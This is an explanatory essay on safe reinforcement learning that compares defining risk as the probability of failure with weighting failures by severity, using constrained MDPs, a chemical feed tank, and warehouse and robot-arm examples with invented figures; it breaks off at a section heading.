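# How safe reinforcement learning defines risk, and whether it should model severity

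## What risk means and what a reinforcement learning agent optimises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should also avoid harm while it pursues reward. Robots, driverless cars and medical treatment are typical applications. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) also include refining language models, where developers want a model to stay helpful without producing toxic or biased text.

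Anyone who builds such an agent has to define what counts as safe, often using a number called risk. Engineers and legislators usually use that word to cover both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Much of safe reinforcement learning defines risk more narrowly, as the probability that the agent ends up in a state its designer has declared unsafe. This definition goes back to work on a chemical feed tank. It treats a scratched shelf and a broken leg as equally bad if the designer has declared both unsafe.

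### Likelihood and consequence

Engineers often trace the two-part definition to Kaplan and Garrick (1981). *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* holds that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the answer is a triplet (s, p, x), where s describes a scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the complete list of triplets, including a residual line for scenarios the analysts failed to think of. The damage x can be a vector, with separate entries for loss of life and loss of property. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives a sample line: a fire or explosion, with a likelihood of 0.01%, causing $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and embarrassment.

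Current law and standards define risk by both probability and severity. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act defines it as the "combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that ..." (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Framing Risk* (2023), part of an AI risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, similarly describes risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the magnitude of its consequences. The EU Act also defines a "serious incident", but by outcome alone: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

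Neither text names an arithmetical operation, but many people read "combination" as multiplication. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) interpreted NIST's "composite measure" as severity times likelihood. They used it to score benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare language models. One flaw they listed is that developers can run a test as often as they like. They gave this flaw a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1.0, so its risk is 0.8. Restricting access to the test cuts the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk to 0.24.

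Kaplan and Garrick thought the product of probability and damage misleading. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 units and a certain loss of 1 unit have the same product, but few people would treat them as the same. They instead summarised a risk as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. To draw it, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The curve's height at the left end is the probability of any damage at all, and it ends on the right at the largest possible damage. An analyst can reduce the curve to one number by assigning a value to each level of damage and taking the average, but Kaplan and Garrick warned that this causes "a great loss of information".

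More recently, Eisenberg and Alderson (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, argue that scenarios, likelihoods and consequences amount to risk only when the analyst treats the likelihoods as probabilities and the consequences as numbers. The analyst can then calculate several measures, including expected loss. An analyst may instead sort the consequences into "operational" and "failed" and add up the probability of the failed states, which gives a measure Eisenberg and Alderson call reliability. In their terms, much of the work described as measuring risk in safe reinforcement learning measures reliability.

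"Risk" has no settled definition, so the field has not simply misused the word. Kaplan recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define it. The committee gave up after four years and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly.

### Reward, cost and the constrained Markov decision process

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At step t, the environment is in state s_t. For a warehouse robot, the state might include the robot's speed and load, and the positions of the robot, shelves and people. The agent takes an action a_t, such as braking or turning. The environment then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on the current state and action, and the agent receives a reward r(s_t, a_t), such as 1 for each parcel it delivers. One run of this process from start to finish is called an episode.

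An agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many authors discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The environment is random, and often the policy is too, so the same policy can earn a different return in each episode. Training therefore aims to maximise the expected return, the average return over all the episodes the policy could produce.

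Nothing in that aim refers to harm unless the designer writes harm into the reward. A popular alternative keeps a second set of books. Alongside the reward, each step carries a cost c(s_t, a_t) that records unsafe behaviour, and the designer sets a budget d for it. The result is a constrained Markov decision process ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the earlier history):

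$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R\mid\pi]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C\mid\pi]\le d$$

$$R=r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\dots$$

$$C=c(s_0,a_0)+c(s_1,a_1)+c(s_2,a_2)+\dots$$

Here R is the return of an episode, C is its total cost, and 𝔼 is the average over the episodes that policy π produces. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within d. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced a well-known training algorithm, allows for several costs, each with its own limit. Recent papers still use this formulation. *SGPC* (2026) poses the problem with one cost and one limit, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a policy "feasible" if its expected total cost does not exceed the threshold.

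The budget applies to an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a process whose temperature must stay below a maximum. The cost is high when the next state is too hot, and low or zero otherwise. A policy that meets the constraint may still overheat the process in some episodes, because the guarantee is only statistical. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this weakness by using the budget and the remaining time to calculate a separate cost limit for each action.

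The designer's choice of c matters more for the question of severity. The cost can be any real number, so a designer may assign 1 to a scraped shelf and 1,000 to an injured person. Wachi and colleagues restrict the cost to the range from 0 to 1, but this still allows the same relative severities, since dividing every cost and the budget by 1,000 leaves the problem unchanged. Many designers nevertheless choose an indicator cost, which is 1 when a step is unsafe and 0 when it is safe. Without discounting, the expected total cost is then the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

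A chance constraint comes at the matter slightly differently, by limiting the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state at all. The two quantities are related by an inequality, which Wachi and colleagues use to compare the formulations:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step})\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

Suppose that in 1% of episodes a robot gets wedged against a shelf for ten steps. Its failure probability is 0.01, while its average count of unsafe steps per episode is 0.10. Chance constraints, which limit the failure probability, are hard to solve directly, so some researchers limit the average count instead. This is more cautious, because an average count below 0.05 guarantees a failure probability below 0.05. Neither quantity depends on how bad an unsafe step is.

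### Two policies for a warehouse robot

An example with invented figures shows how much this omission matters. A warehouse robot can follow either of two policies, which deliver the same number of parcels. Policy A takes corners tightly and scrapes a shelf in 10% of episodes, but never hurts anyone. Policy B scrapes a shelf in 2% of episodes and injures a person in another 1%. No episode contains more than one accident, and each accident lasts a single step. A scrape counts as 1 unit of harm and an injury as 1,000.

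| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a scraped shelf (harm 1) | 10% | 2% |
| Episodes with an injured person (harm 1,000) | 0% | 1% |
| Failure probability | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Expected harm per episode | 0.10 | 10.02 |

With an indicator cost and a budget of 0.05, policy B passes and policy A fails. If the cost measures harm instead, B's expected total is 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.02, about a hundred times A's, so A passes and B fails under any budget between 0.10 and 10.02. Changing the cost function and its budget reverses the result, even though the robot, the accidents and the training algorithm are the same.

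Policy B is more harmful than A if one injury is worse than eight scrapes, so the ranking does not depend on the exact figure of 1,000. If an injury counts as h units, B's expected harm is 0.02 + 0.01h, which exceeds A's 0.10 when h is greater than 8. A designer could misjudge the severity of an injury by a factor of a hundred and still rank the two policies correctly. A rough scale, with classes such as "minor" and "serious" set well apart, would be enough here.

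It would not always be enough. If B injured someone in one episode out of 100,000, the break-even ratio would rise from 8 to 8,000. B would then be the less harmful policy if an injury counted as 1,000 units, but not if it counted as 10,000. The rarer the severe failure, the more the comparison depends on its exact weight, and exact weights for human injury are the hardest for a designer to defend.

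Eisenberg and Alderson give a close parallel from electricity supply. Their community grid has a 10% chance of a moderate blackout, which leaves 15 megawatt-hours of demand unserved, and a 1% chance of a severe one, which leaves 1,000 unserved. The owner can afford to make only one of them harmless. Dealing with the moderate blackout cuts the probability of failure from 0.11 to 0.01, but the expected shortfall falls only from 11.5 to 10 megawatt-hours. Dealing with the severe blackout cuts the expected shortfall to 1.5 but leaves the probability of failure at 0.10. The owner's best investment therefore depends on which measure they want to minimise. This is true whenever the ratio of the severe shortfall to the moderate one exceeds the ratio of the moderate blackout's probability to the severe one's, which is 10 here. If the severe blackout left only 100 megawatt-hours unserved, dealing with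 the moderate one would be the better investment on both measures.

The conflict also depends on where the engineer sets the threshold for failure. Eisenberg and Alderson counted any shortfall above 10 megawatt-hours as a failure. If the threshold had been above 15, the moderate blackout would not have counted, and both measures would have favoured dealing with the severe one. Redefining failure also removes the conflict in the warehouse example. If only injuries count as failures, policy A has a failure probability of 0 and policy B of 0.01, which agrees with the ranking by harm. A limit of 0.05 would then allow both policies, so the limit would have to change too. A designer who uses failure probability has therefore already judged severity once, when deciding which events count as failures.

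The probability of failure does not change when failures become less harmful but no less frequent. In *Risk Structures*, Gleirscher (2019) observes that for many hazards engineers can reduce only the likelihood or only the severity, and he discusses the car airbag, which does not prevent a collision but makes it much less harmful. Suppose a padded bumper reduced the harm of each of policy B's injuries from 1,000 units to 5. Expected harm would fall from 10.02 to 0.07, below that of policy A. The failure probability would stay at 0.03, so an agent that minimised it would have no reason to prefer the padded robot, or to slow down near people if that made collisions gentler but no rarer.

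Expected harm can also hide important differences between policies. A third policy that scraped ten shelves in every episode would have an expected harm of 10, practically the same as B's, although most managers would regard scratched shelves and an occasional injured colleague as different problems. This is a version of Kaplan and Garrick's objection to the product. Their curves preserve the difference. The curve for A begins at 0.10 and ends at a harm of 1, while the curve for B begins at 0.03 and continues at 0.01 up to a harm of 1,000. Failure probability is only the height of each curve at its left end. Measures such as value at risk and conditional value at risk focus on the right end, where the worst outcomes lie.

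Failure probability still has practical advantages: the designer doesn't have to decide how many scraped shelves equal one injury, and it is easier to estimate. Policy B has about a 5% chance of completing 100 test episodes without any accident, but about a 37% chance of completing them without an injury. A tester who saw no injury would estimate B's expected harm at about 0.02 and judge it the better policy by both measures. Kaplan and Garrick addressed this problem by replacing the single probability for each scenario with a probability distribution over its frequency, which turns the risk curve into a family of curves. A hundred episodes without an injury would narrow the family somewhat, but an injury frequency of one in a hundred would remain well inside it.

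## Risk as the probability of failure in a chemical feed tank

A distillation column separates a mixture of liquids and runs best when the mixture arrives at a steady rate. The streams that supply it fluctuate, so a plant may place a feed tank upstream to absorb the surges. The tank's controller tries to hold the outflow at a target rate, but if it ignores the inflow, the tank may overfill or run low. Li, Wendt and colleagues (2002), in *Optimal operation of distillation processes under uncertain inflows*, treated this as a problem with a chance constraint. The controller had to keep the outflow as close as possible to the target, while the probability that the level stayed within its limits for the whole run had to be at least a given value. Their solution relied on a linear equation for the level and on normally distributed inflows.

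Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, applied reinforcement learning to the same tank. A reinforcement learning agent does not need a formula for the inflows if it can practise on simulated or recorded ones, but it does need a definition of risk that it can learn from experience. They took theirs from *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001), which defines the risk of a state as the probability that the agent, starting there, will ever enter an error state.

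### A probability that behaves like a cost

Let Φ be the set of error states. The risk of policy π from state s is

$$\rho^{\pi}(s)=\Pr(s_t\in\Phi\ \text{for some } t\mid s_0=s,\ \pi)$$

Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate expected sums, so Geibel and Wysotzki expressed the probability of an error as an expected sum by changing what happens after one. When the agent first enters an error state, it receives a penalty of 1 and moves to an extra state that it can never leave. All other steps have a penalty of 0, including those in the extra state.

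The proof that risk equals expected total cost is then short. An episode can contain at most one costly step, because the first error ends it. Its total cost C is therefore 1 if the agent ever enters an error state and 0 if it never does. The average of a quantity that is either 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[C\mid\pi]=1\cdot\Pr(C=1)+0\cdot\Pr(C=0)=\rho^{\pi}(s)$$

The change doesn't affect anything before the first error, so this is also the probability of an error in the original process. The agent can now learn risk the same way it learns return. After each step, it moves its risk estimate for the old state towards the cost of that step plus its risk estimate for the new state.

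The proof requires the episode to end at the first error. For the warehouse robot that got wedged against a shelf, the failure probability and the average number of unsafe steps differed only because the episode continued after the first unsafe step. The equality also fails with discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error after 100 steps counts as only 0.37 of an error.

Researchers still define risk this way, but some do not stop the episode when a failure occurs. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) let the episode continue and give the whole trajectory one score, which is in effect 1 if any state in it was unsafe and 0 otherwise. The average score is again the probability of failure. They used this method to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone.

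The probability of ever failing is hard to use as a measure of risk in tasks without a natural end. A robot with a 0.1% chance of failing at each step has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps, and given enough time it will almost certainly fail. Every policy with some chance of failure at each step would then have a risk of 1, however careful it was. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares policies by how fast the probability of survival shrinks from one step to the next. Its analysis also stops at the first failure, and the paper states that it does not distinguish between failure modes. The tank avoids the problem of endless tasks because each run lasts only 16 steps.

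### Raising the weight on return

The user of the algorithm chooses a limit ω on risk, such as 0.10. The aim is to find the policy with the highest value, meaning the highest expected return V, among those whose risk is at most ω. Geibel and Wysotzki combined the two quantities in a weighted criterion:

$$V_{\xi}^{\pi}(s)=\xi\,V^{\pi}(s)-\rho^{\pi}(s)$$

When the weight ξ is 0, the agent learns only to avoid errors. If the resulting policy's risk still exceeds ω, no policy can meet the limit, assuming the agent has learned well. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ and the agent learns again. A larger ξ gives return more weight, so the new policy has a higher return and usually a higher risk. The search continues until a further increase in ξ would push the risk above ω.

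They first tried this on a 6×6 grid world where an agent moves from cell to cell and some cells are error states. With ω = 0.13, the search ended at ξ = 0.64. A variant that discounted the risk during learning, but checked the undiscounted risk when choosing ξ, produced the same policy.

The search is a heuristic and can miss the best permitted policy. Suppose an agent has three policies, with invented values of 0, 0.4 and 1 and risks of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Under a risk limit of 0.1, it should choose the second. But the first policy scores highest whenever the weight ξ is below 0.2, and the third scores highest whenever ξ is above 0.2. No weight selects the second policy, so the algorithm would choose the first, which has a value of 0.

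### Sixteen steps of the tank

The preferred outflow in the experiment was 0.8, and the agent could choose among 21 rates from 0.55 to 1.05. At each step, it lost reward equal to the squared difference between its chosen rate and 0.8. The tank level started at 0.40 and had to stay between 0.25 and 0.75.

The average inflow began at 1.8, fell to 0.2 in the second half of the run and recovered to 1.2 at the end. Each step changed the level by a tenth of the difference between inflow and outflow. If the controller held the outflow at 0.8 throughout, average inflows would raise the level to 0.74 after four steps, just below the upper limit, and later lower it to 0.32. Actual inflows varied around these averages, and an unusually high inflow at one step tended to be followed by a high inflow at the next. The distribution that Geibel and Wysotzki took from Li and colleagues implies that a constant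 outflow of 0.8 would leave the tank too full after the fourth step in about 30% of runs, and too empty after the fourteenth in about 13%. Hardly any runs would do both, so this policy would fail more than 40% of the time.

A safer controller has to let out more liquid than is ideal for the column while the inflow is high, and less when the inflow drops. Li and colleagues had calculated a schedule of outflows that was fixed before the run began. Geibel and Wysotzki trained one agent to produce such a schedule and another to choose each outflow after observing the current liquid level. The first agent needed a record of its past actions, because the step number alone does not show how much liquid it has already let out.

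They trained each kind of agent ten times and tested every resulting controller on 1,000 runs. The table gives the total squared deviation from the preferred outflow (lower is better), averaged over the ten trainings for the learned controllers.

| Controller | Level within limits in at least 80% of runs | Level within limits in at least 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, calculated | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
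| Fixed schedule, learned | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Responds to the level, learned | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The controller that responded to the level beat the calculated schedule at both settings, by 38% and 59%. Much of this advantage probably came from using the level, which a fixed schedule cannot do. Comparing the two schedules is fairer to the mathematical method. The learned schedule had a 15% lower deviation at the looser limit and a 29% higher one at the stricter limit. The experiment therefore showed that an agent could learn to stay within a probability limit while keeping its deviation competitive, but not that learning was the better way to calculate a schedule when the inflow distribution is known.

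### A dangerous policy with no variability

Many earlier methods for cautious reinforcement learning defined risk by how much the return varies, or by the worst return that could occur. Geibel and Wysotzki tested one of these methods on the tank. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mihatsch and Neuneier, 2002) introduced it, changing the learning rule so that outcomes worse than expected count for more than outcomes better than expected. A parameter between −1 and 1 controls this weighting. Positive values make the agent averse to risk, and negative values make it seek risk.

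The parameter made practically no difference. Whether it was set to make the agent cautious or reckless, the agent learned to hold the outflow at 0.8, the policy that fails in more than 40% of runs. This happened because the reward depended only on the chosen outflow, so holding it at 0.8 produced a return of exactly zero in every run, whatever happened to the tank. Zero was the best possible return, and it was also this policy's average and worst return, with no variance. The learning rule therefore treated runs in which the tank overfilled the same as all the others.

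García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite Geibel and Wysotzki when they warn against variance-based criteria for problems where a policy with little variance can carry a large risk. The tank test is slightly unfair because its designers left failure out of the reward and then tested whether a method that uses only the reward would avoid it. A large enough penalty for overfilling would have made the return vary, and the method could have acted on that variance. But the designers would then have had to choose the penalty, which Geibel and Wysotzki wanted to avoid.

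### The case for leaving severity out

They limited the probability of failure instead of penalizing failure in the return for two reasons. In some plants an error leads to an explosion that affects human lives, and they objected on moral grounds to including the harm from such an event in the return. A limit also lets the user control the probability of failure directly by setting ω.

The moral reason for keeping risk separate from the return is that nobody then has to trade lives against smooth operation of a column. The designer could still weight failures by severity instead of counting each one as 1, for example by assigning 1 to a tank that runs slightly low and 100 to one that overfills. Someone would have to defend that ratio, but it would compare one harm with another, which many people find easier to accept than comparing a harm with production. However, the total would no longer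 be a probability, and "at most 10% of runs" is easier to explain to a plant's neighbours than "at most 10 points of harm".

If every failure does the same harm, h, then limiting the probability of failure to ω is the same as limiting expected harm to hω, so modelling severity adds little. But even the simple version of the tank can fail in two ways. When the outflow is held at 0.8, the tank overfills more than twice as often as it runs low, and the criterion adds the two probabilities. Overfilling could spill a dangerous liquid, while a low level might only interrupt the supply to the column. Yet a controller that removed all the low-level failures would reduce the measured risk by the same amount as one that removed an equal number of spills. Geibel and Wysotzki also formulated a fuller version that adds limits on the concentrations of the two substances. In that version, feed of the wrong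 composition counts as the same kind of error as an overfilled tank.

The practical reason is stronger. With a fixed penalty, the operator learns how often the tank fails only after training, and that frequency changes if the inflows change. With ω, the operator sets the acceptable frequency in advance and can check it by counting failures in test runs. At a limit of 10%, 1,000 runs are enough to estimate the true frequency to within about two percentage points. The limit for an explosion would need to be far lower, and counting works much less well for such rare failures, just as 100 test episodes could miss the warehouse robot's injuries. García and Fernández describe a related problem during learning, which is that the agent must visit error states repeatedly before it can estimate their risk. Those visits are harmless in simulation but unacceptable in a real tank that might explode.

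Choosing ω also requires a judgement of severity. A manager might accept poor feed in one run out of ten, but no one would accept an explosion that often. García and Fernández list the choice of threshold among the main drawbacks of constrained methods, because a poor choice makes the method too permissive or too restrictive. If a single ω covers every kind of failure, it has to be low enough for the most serious one, and the controller must then avoid minor failures just as strictly. A limit chosen to suit minor failures would allow far too many serious ones.

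### After the first violation

Geibel and Wysotzki write that once the tank has broken a limit, later violations "do not make things worse" with respect to the chance constraint. This is correct, because under that constraint a single breach makes the whole run a failure, whatever happens next. They therefore gave error states a value of zero, reasoning that the controller could return to the preferred outflow of 0.8 and lose no further reward.

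For an operator, the minutes after a breach may matter most. A tank that is slightly too full for one step can do much less damage than one that keeps filling, and the operator can influence the outcome by opening the outlet. The agent has no incentive to learn this, and no opportunity, because the episode ends at the breach. It is assumed to respond to an overfull tank by letting out whatever suits the column. The criterion also does not account for how far the level exceeds the limit, so levels of 0.76 and 0.95 are both errors with a cost of 1.

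*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) relaxes this somewhat by requiring that an episode's total discounted cost stay within a budget with at least a given probability, where each step can cost anything from 0 to 1. A designer could assign small costs to slight overfilling and larger ones to serious overfilling, so that brief, slight overfilling stayed within the budget and prolonged, serious overfilling exceeded it. If the budget is 0 and only unsafe steps have a cost, the formulation reduces to Geibel and Wysotzki's limit. With a positive budget, further harm stops counting only after the budget is exceeded, so an episode that exceeds it tenfold counts the same as one that barely exceeds it.

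### The implied price of a failure

The separation between return and risk is also less complete than it looks. Suppose return and risk use the same discount factor γ. Write r_t for the reward at step t and c_t for the failure cost, which is 1 on entering an error state and 0 otherwise. The weighted criterion then becomes

$$\xi V^{\pi}-\rho^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(\xi r_t-c_t)\Big]=\xi\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r_t-\frac{c_t}{\xi}\Big)\Big]$$

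Multiplying a criterion by a positive number does not change which policy is best, so the agent behaves as if it had a single reward from which the designer subtracted 1/ξ for each failure. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge this equivalence. It applies to the tank, where neither reward nor risk was discounted. They tried weights of up to 20 there, which correspond to penalties as low as 0.05. The grid world's final weight of 0.64 would correspond to a penalty of 1.56 if the discount factors matched. When only the reward is discounted, no single penalty reproduces the criterion, because a failure at step t of an episode is then equivalent to a penalty of 1/(ξγ^t) at that step, which rises with t.

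The results for the tank allow a rough estimate of how much extra squared deviation was needed to avoid each failure. When the permitted failure probability fell from 20% to 10%, the squared deviation of the controller that responded to the level rose by 0.0124. If failures occurred as often as each limit permitted, this is about 0.12 per failure avoided. Running the column for one step at the highest or lowest permitted outflow adds 0.0625, so a failure in effect counted as being as bad as two such steps. For the learned fixed schedule, the same calculation gives 0.52, or about eight steps. The tank, the failures and the limits were the same in both cases. The figure was four times as high for the schedule only because a controller without measurements of the level has to deviate more to avoid a failure.

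In optimisation, such a price is called a shadow price. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains it as the value of one more unit of the constrained resource, which in the tank is a slightly higher permitted probability of failure. Many current algorithms adjust the price during training instead of searching over a series of weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a "learned price of constraint violation", which rises while the safety cost is above the budget and can fall once the policy has become cautious. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weight to combine separate estimates for reward and constraint, as in the feed tank, and updates the weight after each episode.

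A defender of the probability limit can reply that a shadow price is not a valuation of human life. It measures how much performance would be lost by making the tank slightly safer, and it is a result of the calculation rather than an input. That is true, and it means the designer has not secretly priced an explosion. But the shadow price can still show that ω is badly chosen. If the tank's owner reckons that one unit of squared deviation costs €10,000 in lost product, avoiding one more failure would cost about €1,240 at the limits in the experiment. The limit might be sensible if a failure means a batch of poor feed, but it is much too loose if a failure means an explosion. The owner can see this without deciding exactly what a life is worth.

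## Robots that learn from a single failure label

The feed tank had only one level to keep within two limits, but a walking robot has a dozen or more joints, and nobody can list in advance every combination of angles and speeds that will end in a fall. Detecting a fall is much easier. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots with only that information. After each step, the robot receives a cost of 1 if it has just failed catastrophically and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode, so the expected total cost is the probability of failure, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's tank.

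The aim was also to keep the robot safe while it learned, so it needed a usable estimate of risk after only a few failures.

### A deliberately pessimistic estimate

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a network that predicts the long-run consequences of an action. The safety critic Q_C(s, a) estimates the probability that the robot will eventually fail if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. Early in training, such a network may rate an action as safe only because it has no data about it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore trained it to err on the high side, by minimising

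$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q_C(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The squared term trains the estimates in the usual way, moving each one towards a target y, which is the failure label for that step plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The term in large brackets lowers the estimates for actions in the recorded data and raises them for actions the current policy would choose. The weight α sets the strength of this second adjustment.

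The effect is easiest to see if the critic is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

$$Q_C(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy chooses the action and b(a|s) is how often the action occurs in the data for that state. The experiments used α = 0.5. If the policy now chooses an action 20% more often than the data does, its estimated failure probability rises by 0.1. If the policy chooses it 20% less often, the estimate falls by 0.1. The critic is therefore pessimistic on average about what the robot is likely to do, but not about every single action. The discount factor of 0.99 works against this pessimism for distant failures: one that is 500 steps away, the length of a full episode, counts for less than 1% of an immediate one.

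### Rejecting risky actions

Before the robot moves, its policy proposes an action and the critic rates it. If the rating is above a threshold ε, the robot rejects the action and the policy proposes another. In practice the policy makes up to 100 proposals and the robot takes the one with the lowest rating, even if all of them are above the threshold. The threshold depends on the overall limit χ on the probability of failure and on how often the robot failed in the previous round of training:

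$$\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-\text{previous failure rate})$$

With the limit of 0.03 used in the experiments, a round without failures gives a threshold of 0.0003. If the robot failed in more than 3% of the previous episodes, the threshold is negative. No probability can be that low, so the robot takes the action with the lowest failure probability, as estimated by the critic.

When updating the policy, the algorithm also uses the critic's estimated failure probability, which it multiplies by an adjustable weight and subtracts from the advantage in reward. This weight is a shadow price like the one implied in the feed tank. A further constraint limits how much the policy can change in one update, because the critic's estimates are least reliable for unfamiliar behaviour.

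### Five simulated tasks

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, each with its own definition of catastrophic failure. In two, a point-like agent and a car had to cross an area containing traps. In another two, a robot arm pushed a block across a table and failed if the block toppled or its centre left a marked rectangle. In the last, a four-legged robot earned reward for walking fast and failed if it fell. It began with a controller that could already stand, because learning to walk from scratch was too hard for all the methods.

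The experiments compared the new method with constrained policy optimisation, ordinary reinforcement learning, a version that subtracted 10 from the reward for each failure, and a critic made of 20 networks that used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Across four random seeds, the new method cut the rate of failure during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. Constrained policy optimisation and the 20-network critic also came close to zero failures eventually, but took longer, so the new method's advantage was mainly that it failed less during training.

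The robots failed quite often at the start, even when the limit was zero, because a critic that learns only from failures needs some to learn from. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

A theorem in the paper gives an upper bound that the failure probability of each new policy is very likely to respect. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99 and their limit of 0.01 on how much the policy may change in one update, the bound is approximately

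$$\chi+\zeta-100\,\Delta+1400\,\epsilon_C$$

Here ζ is the error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, and ε_C measures how much the new policy's actions could raise the risk in the worst state. Pessimism helps because a larger Δ lowers the bound. But in the paper's worst case, ε_C is 2, and Δ would have to exceed 28 to compensate, which is impossible because the critic's ratings cannot exceed 1. The evidence that the robots stayed near the 3% limit therefore comes from the simulations, not the theorem.

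### Other ways to predict failure

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) uses the same kind of label but trains a classifier. The classifier learns to distinguish actions that led to failure from a random sample of all actions, because nobody can be sure that an action is safe when it might lead to a failure later. If the classifier's output is F, then Bayes' theorem gives the probability of failure as F/(1 − F), so Zhang and Guo restrict F to values between 0 and 0.5 to keep the probability from exceeding 1.

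They used this probability to stop training episodes early when the predicted risk exceeded 0.9, and to reduce the agent's reward at each step in proportion to the predicted risk. They set the penalty so that the worst safe episode would score better than the best unsafe one. The penalty's size depends on the range of possible rewards, the length of the episode and the risk threshold, but not on how much harm the failure does. They tested the method in three runs on each of four simulated robots. Compared with a leading method that learns a model of the environment, it did slightly worse on two robots and better on the other two. It clearly outperformed two methods that don't learn such a model.

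*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) addressed uncertainty more directly. Its agent can observe which nearby states are unsafe, but cannot predict exactly where its actions will take it. From counts of the transitions it has observed, it estimates the probability of entering an unsafe state within a set number of steps, and the variance of that estimate. It then uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount, to calculate an approximate confidence bound on the risk. If the estimate is 2% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, there is at most a 10% chance that the true risk exceeds 5%. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that bound rises to 17%. The agent can therefore prefer a familiar action to an unfamiliar one with the same estimated risk.

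More recent work, such as EigenSafe (2025) and the humanoid and drone controllers of Mestres and colleagues (2026), has kept the single label.

### Why a single label is attractive

A yes-or-no label is easy to collect. A tilt sensor can detect a fall and a camera can detect a toppled block, whereas scoring the damage would require someone to inspect the robot after every accident. Bharadhwaj and colleagues present this ease as an advantage over methods that expect a graded safety signal at every step. A yes-or-no label also doesn't require people to agree on a scale of harm.

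A failure probability is also convenient because it lies between 0 and 1, so a limit of 0.03 means the same for a robot arm as for a walking robot, and a network can learn it as a classification problem. It is easier to test than expected harm. If a robot completes 100 independent episodes without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below about 3%. If the worst failure counts as 1,000 units of harm, the same episodes show only that expected harm is below about 30 units per episode. Without a maximum severity, they give no upper bound on expected harm.

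### Dropping a box or striking a person

These advantages come at a price once a robot can fail in more than one way. Imagine an arm that carries boxes past a worker and can take either of two routes, with these invented probabilities:

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the box | 0.2% | 2% |
| Strikes the worker | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Probability of failure | 1% | 2.01% |

A perfectly accurate safety critic would assign the short route half the risk of the other route. If both were among the proposed actions, the robot would choose the short one and strike the worker 80 times as often. Pessimistic estimates do not help, because doubling both leaves them in the same order.

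The label also affects what the critic learns. On the long route, the arm drops 200 boxes for each time it strikes the worker, so the critic could predict failures there very accurately while learning almost nothing about the movements that lead to a strike.

The mathematics does not require a single failure label. Bharadhwaj and colleagues first define their problem with several kinds of failure, each with its own limit, then reduce it to one for simplicity. They also note that their analysis holds for a continuous cost. A designer could assign a cost of 0.001 to a dropped box and 1 to a strike, and the critic would then estimate expected harm. The short route would score about 0.008 and the long one 0.00012, so the robot would take the long one. This approach has the same drawbacks as weighting failures in the feed tank.

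### Two meanings of "equally severe"

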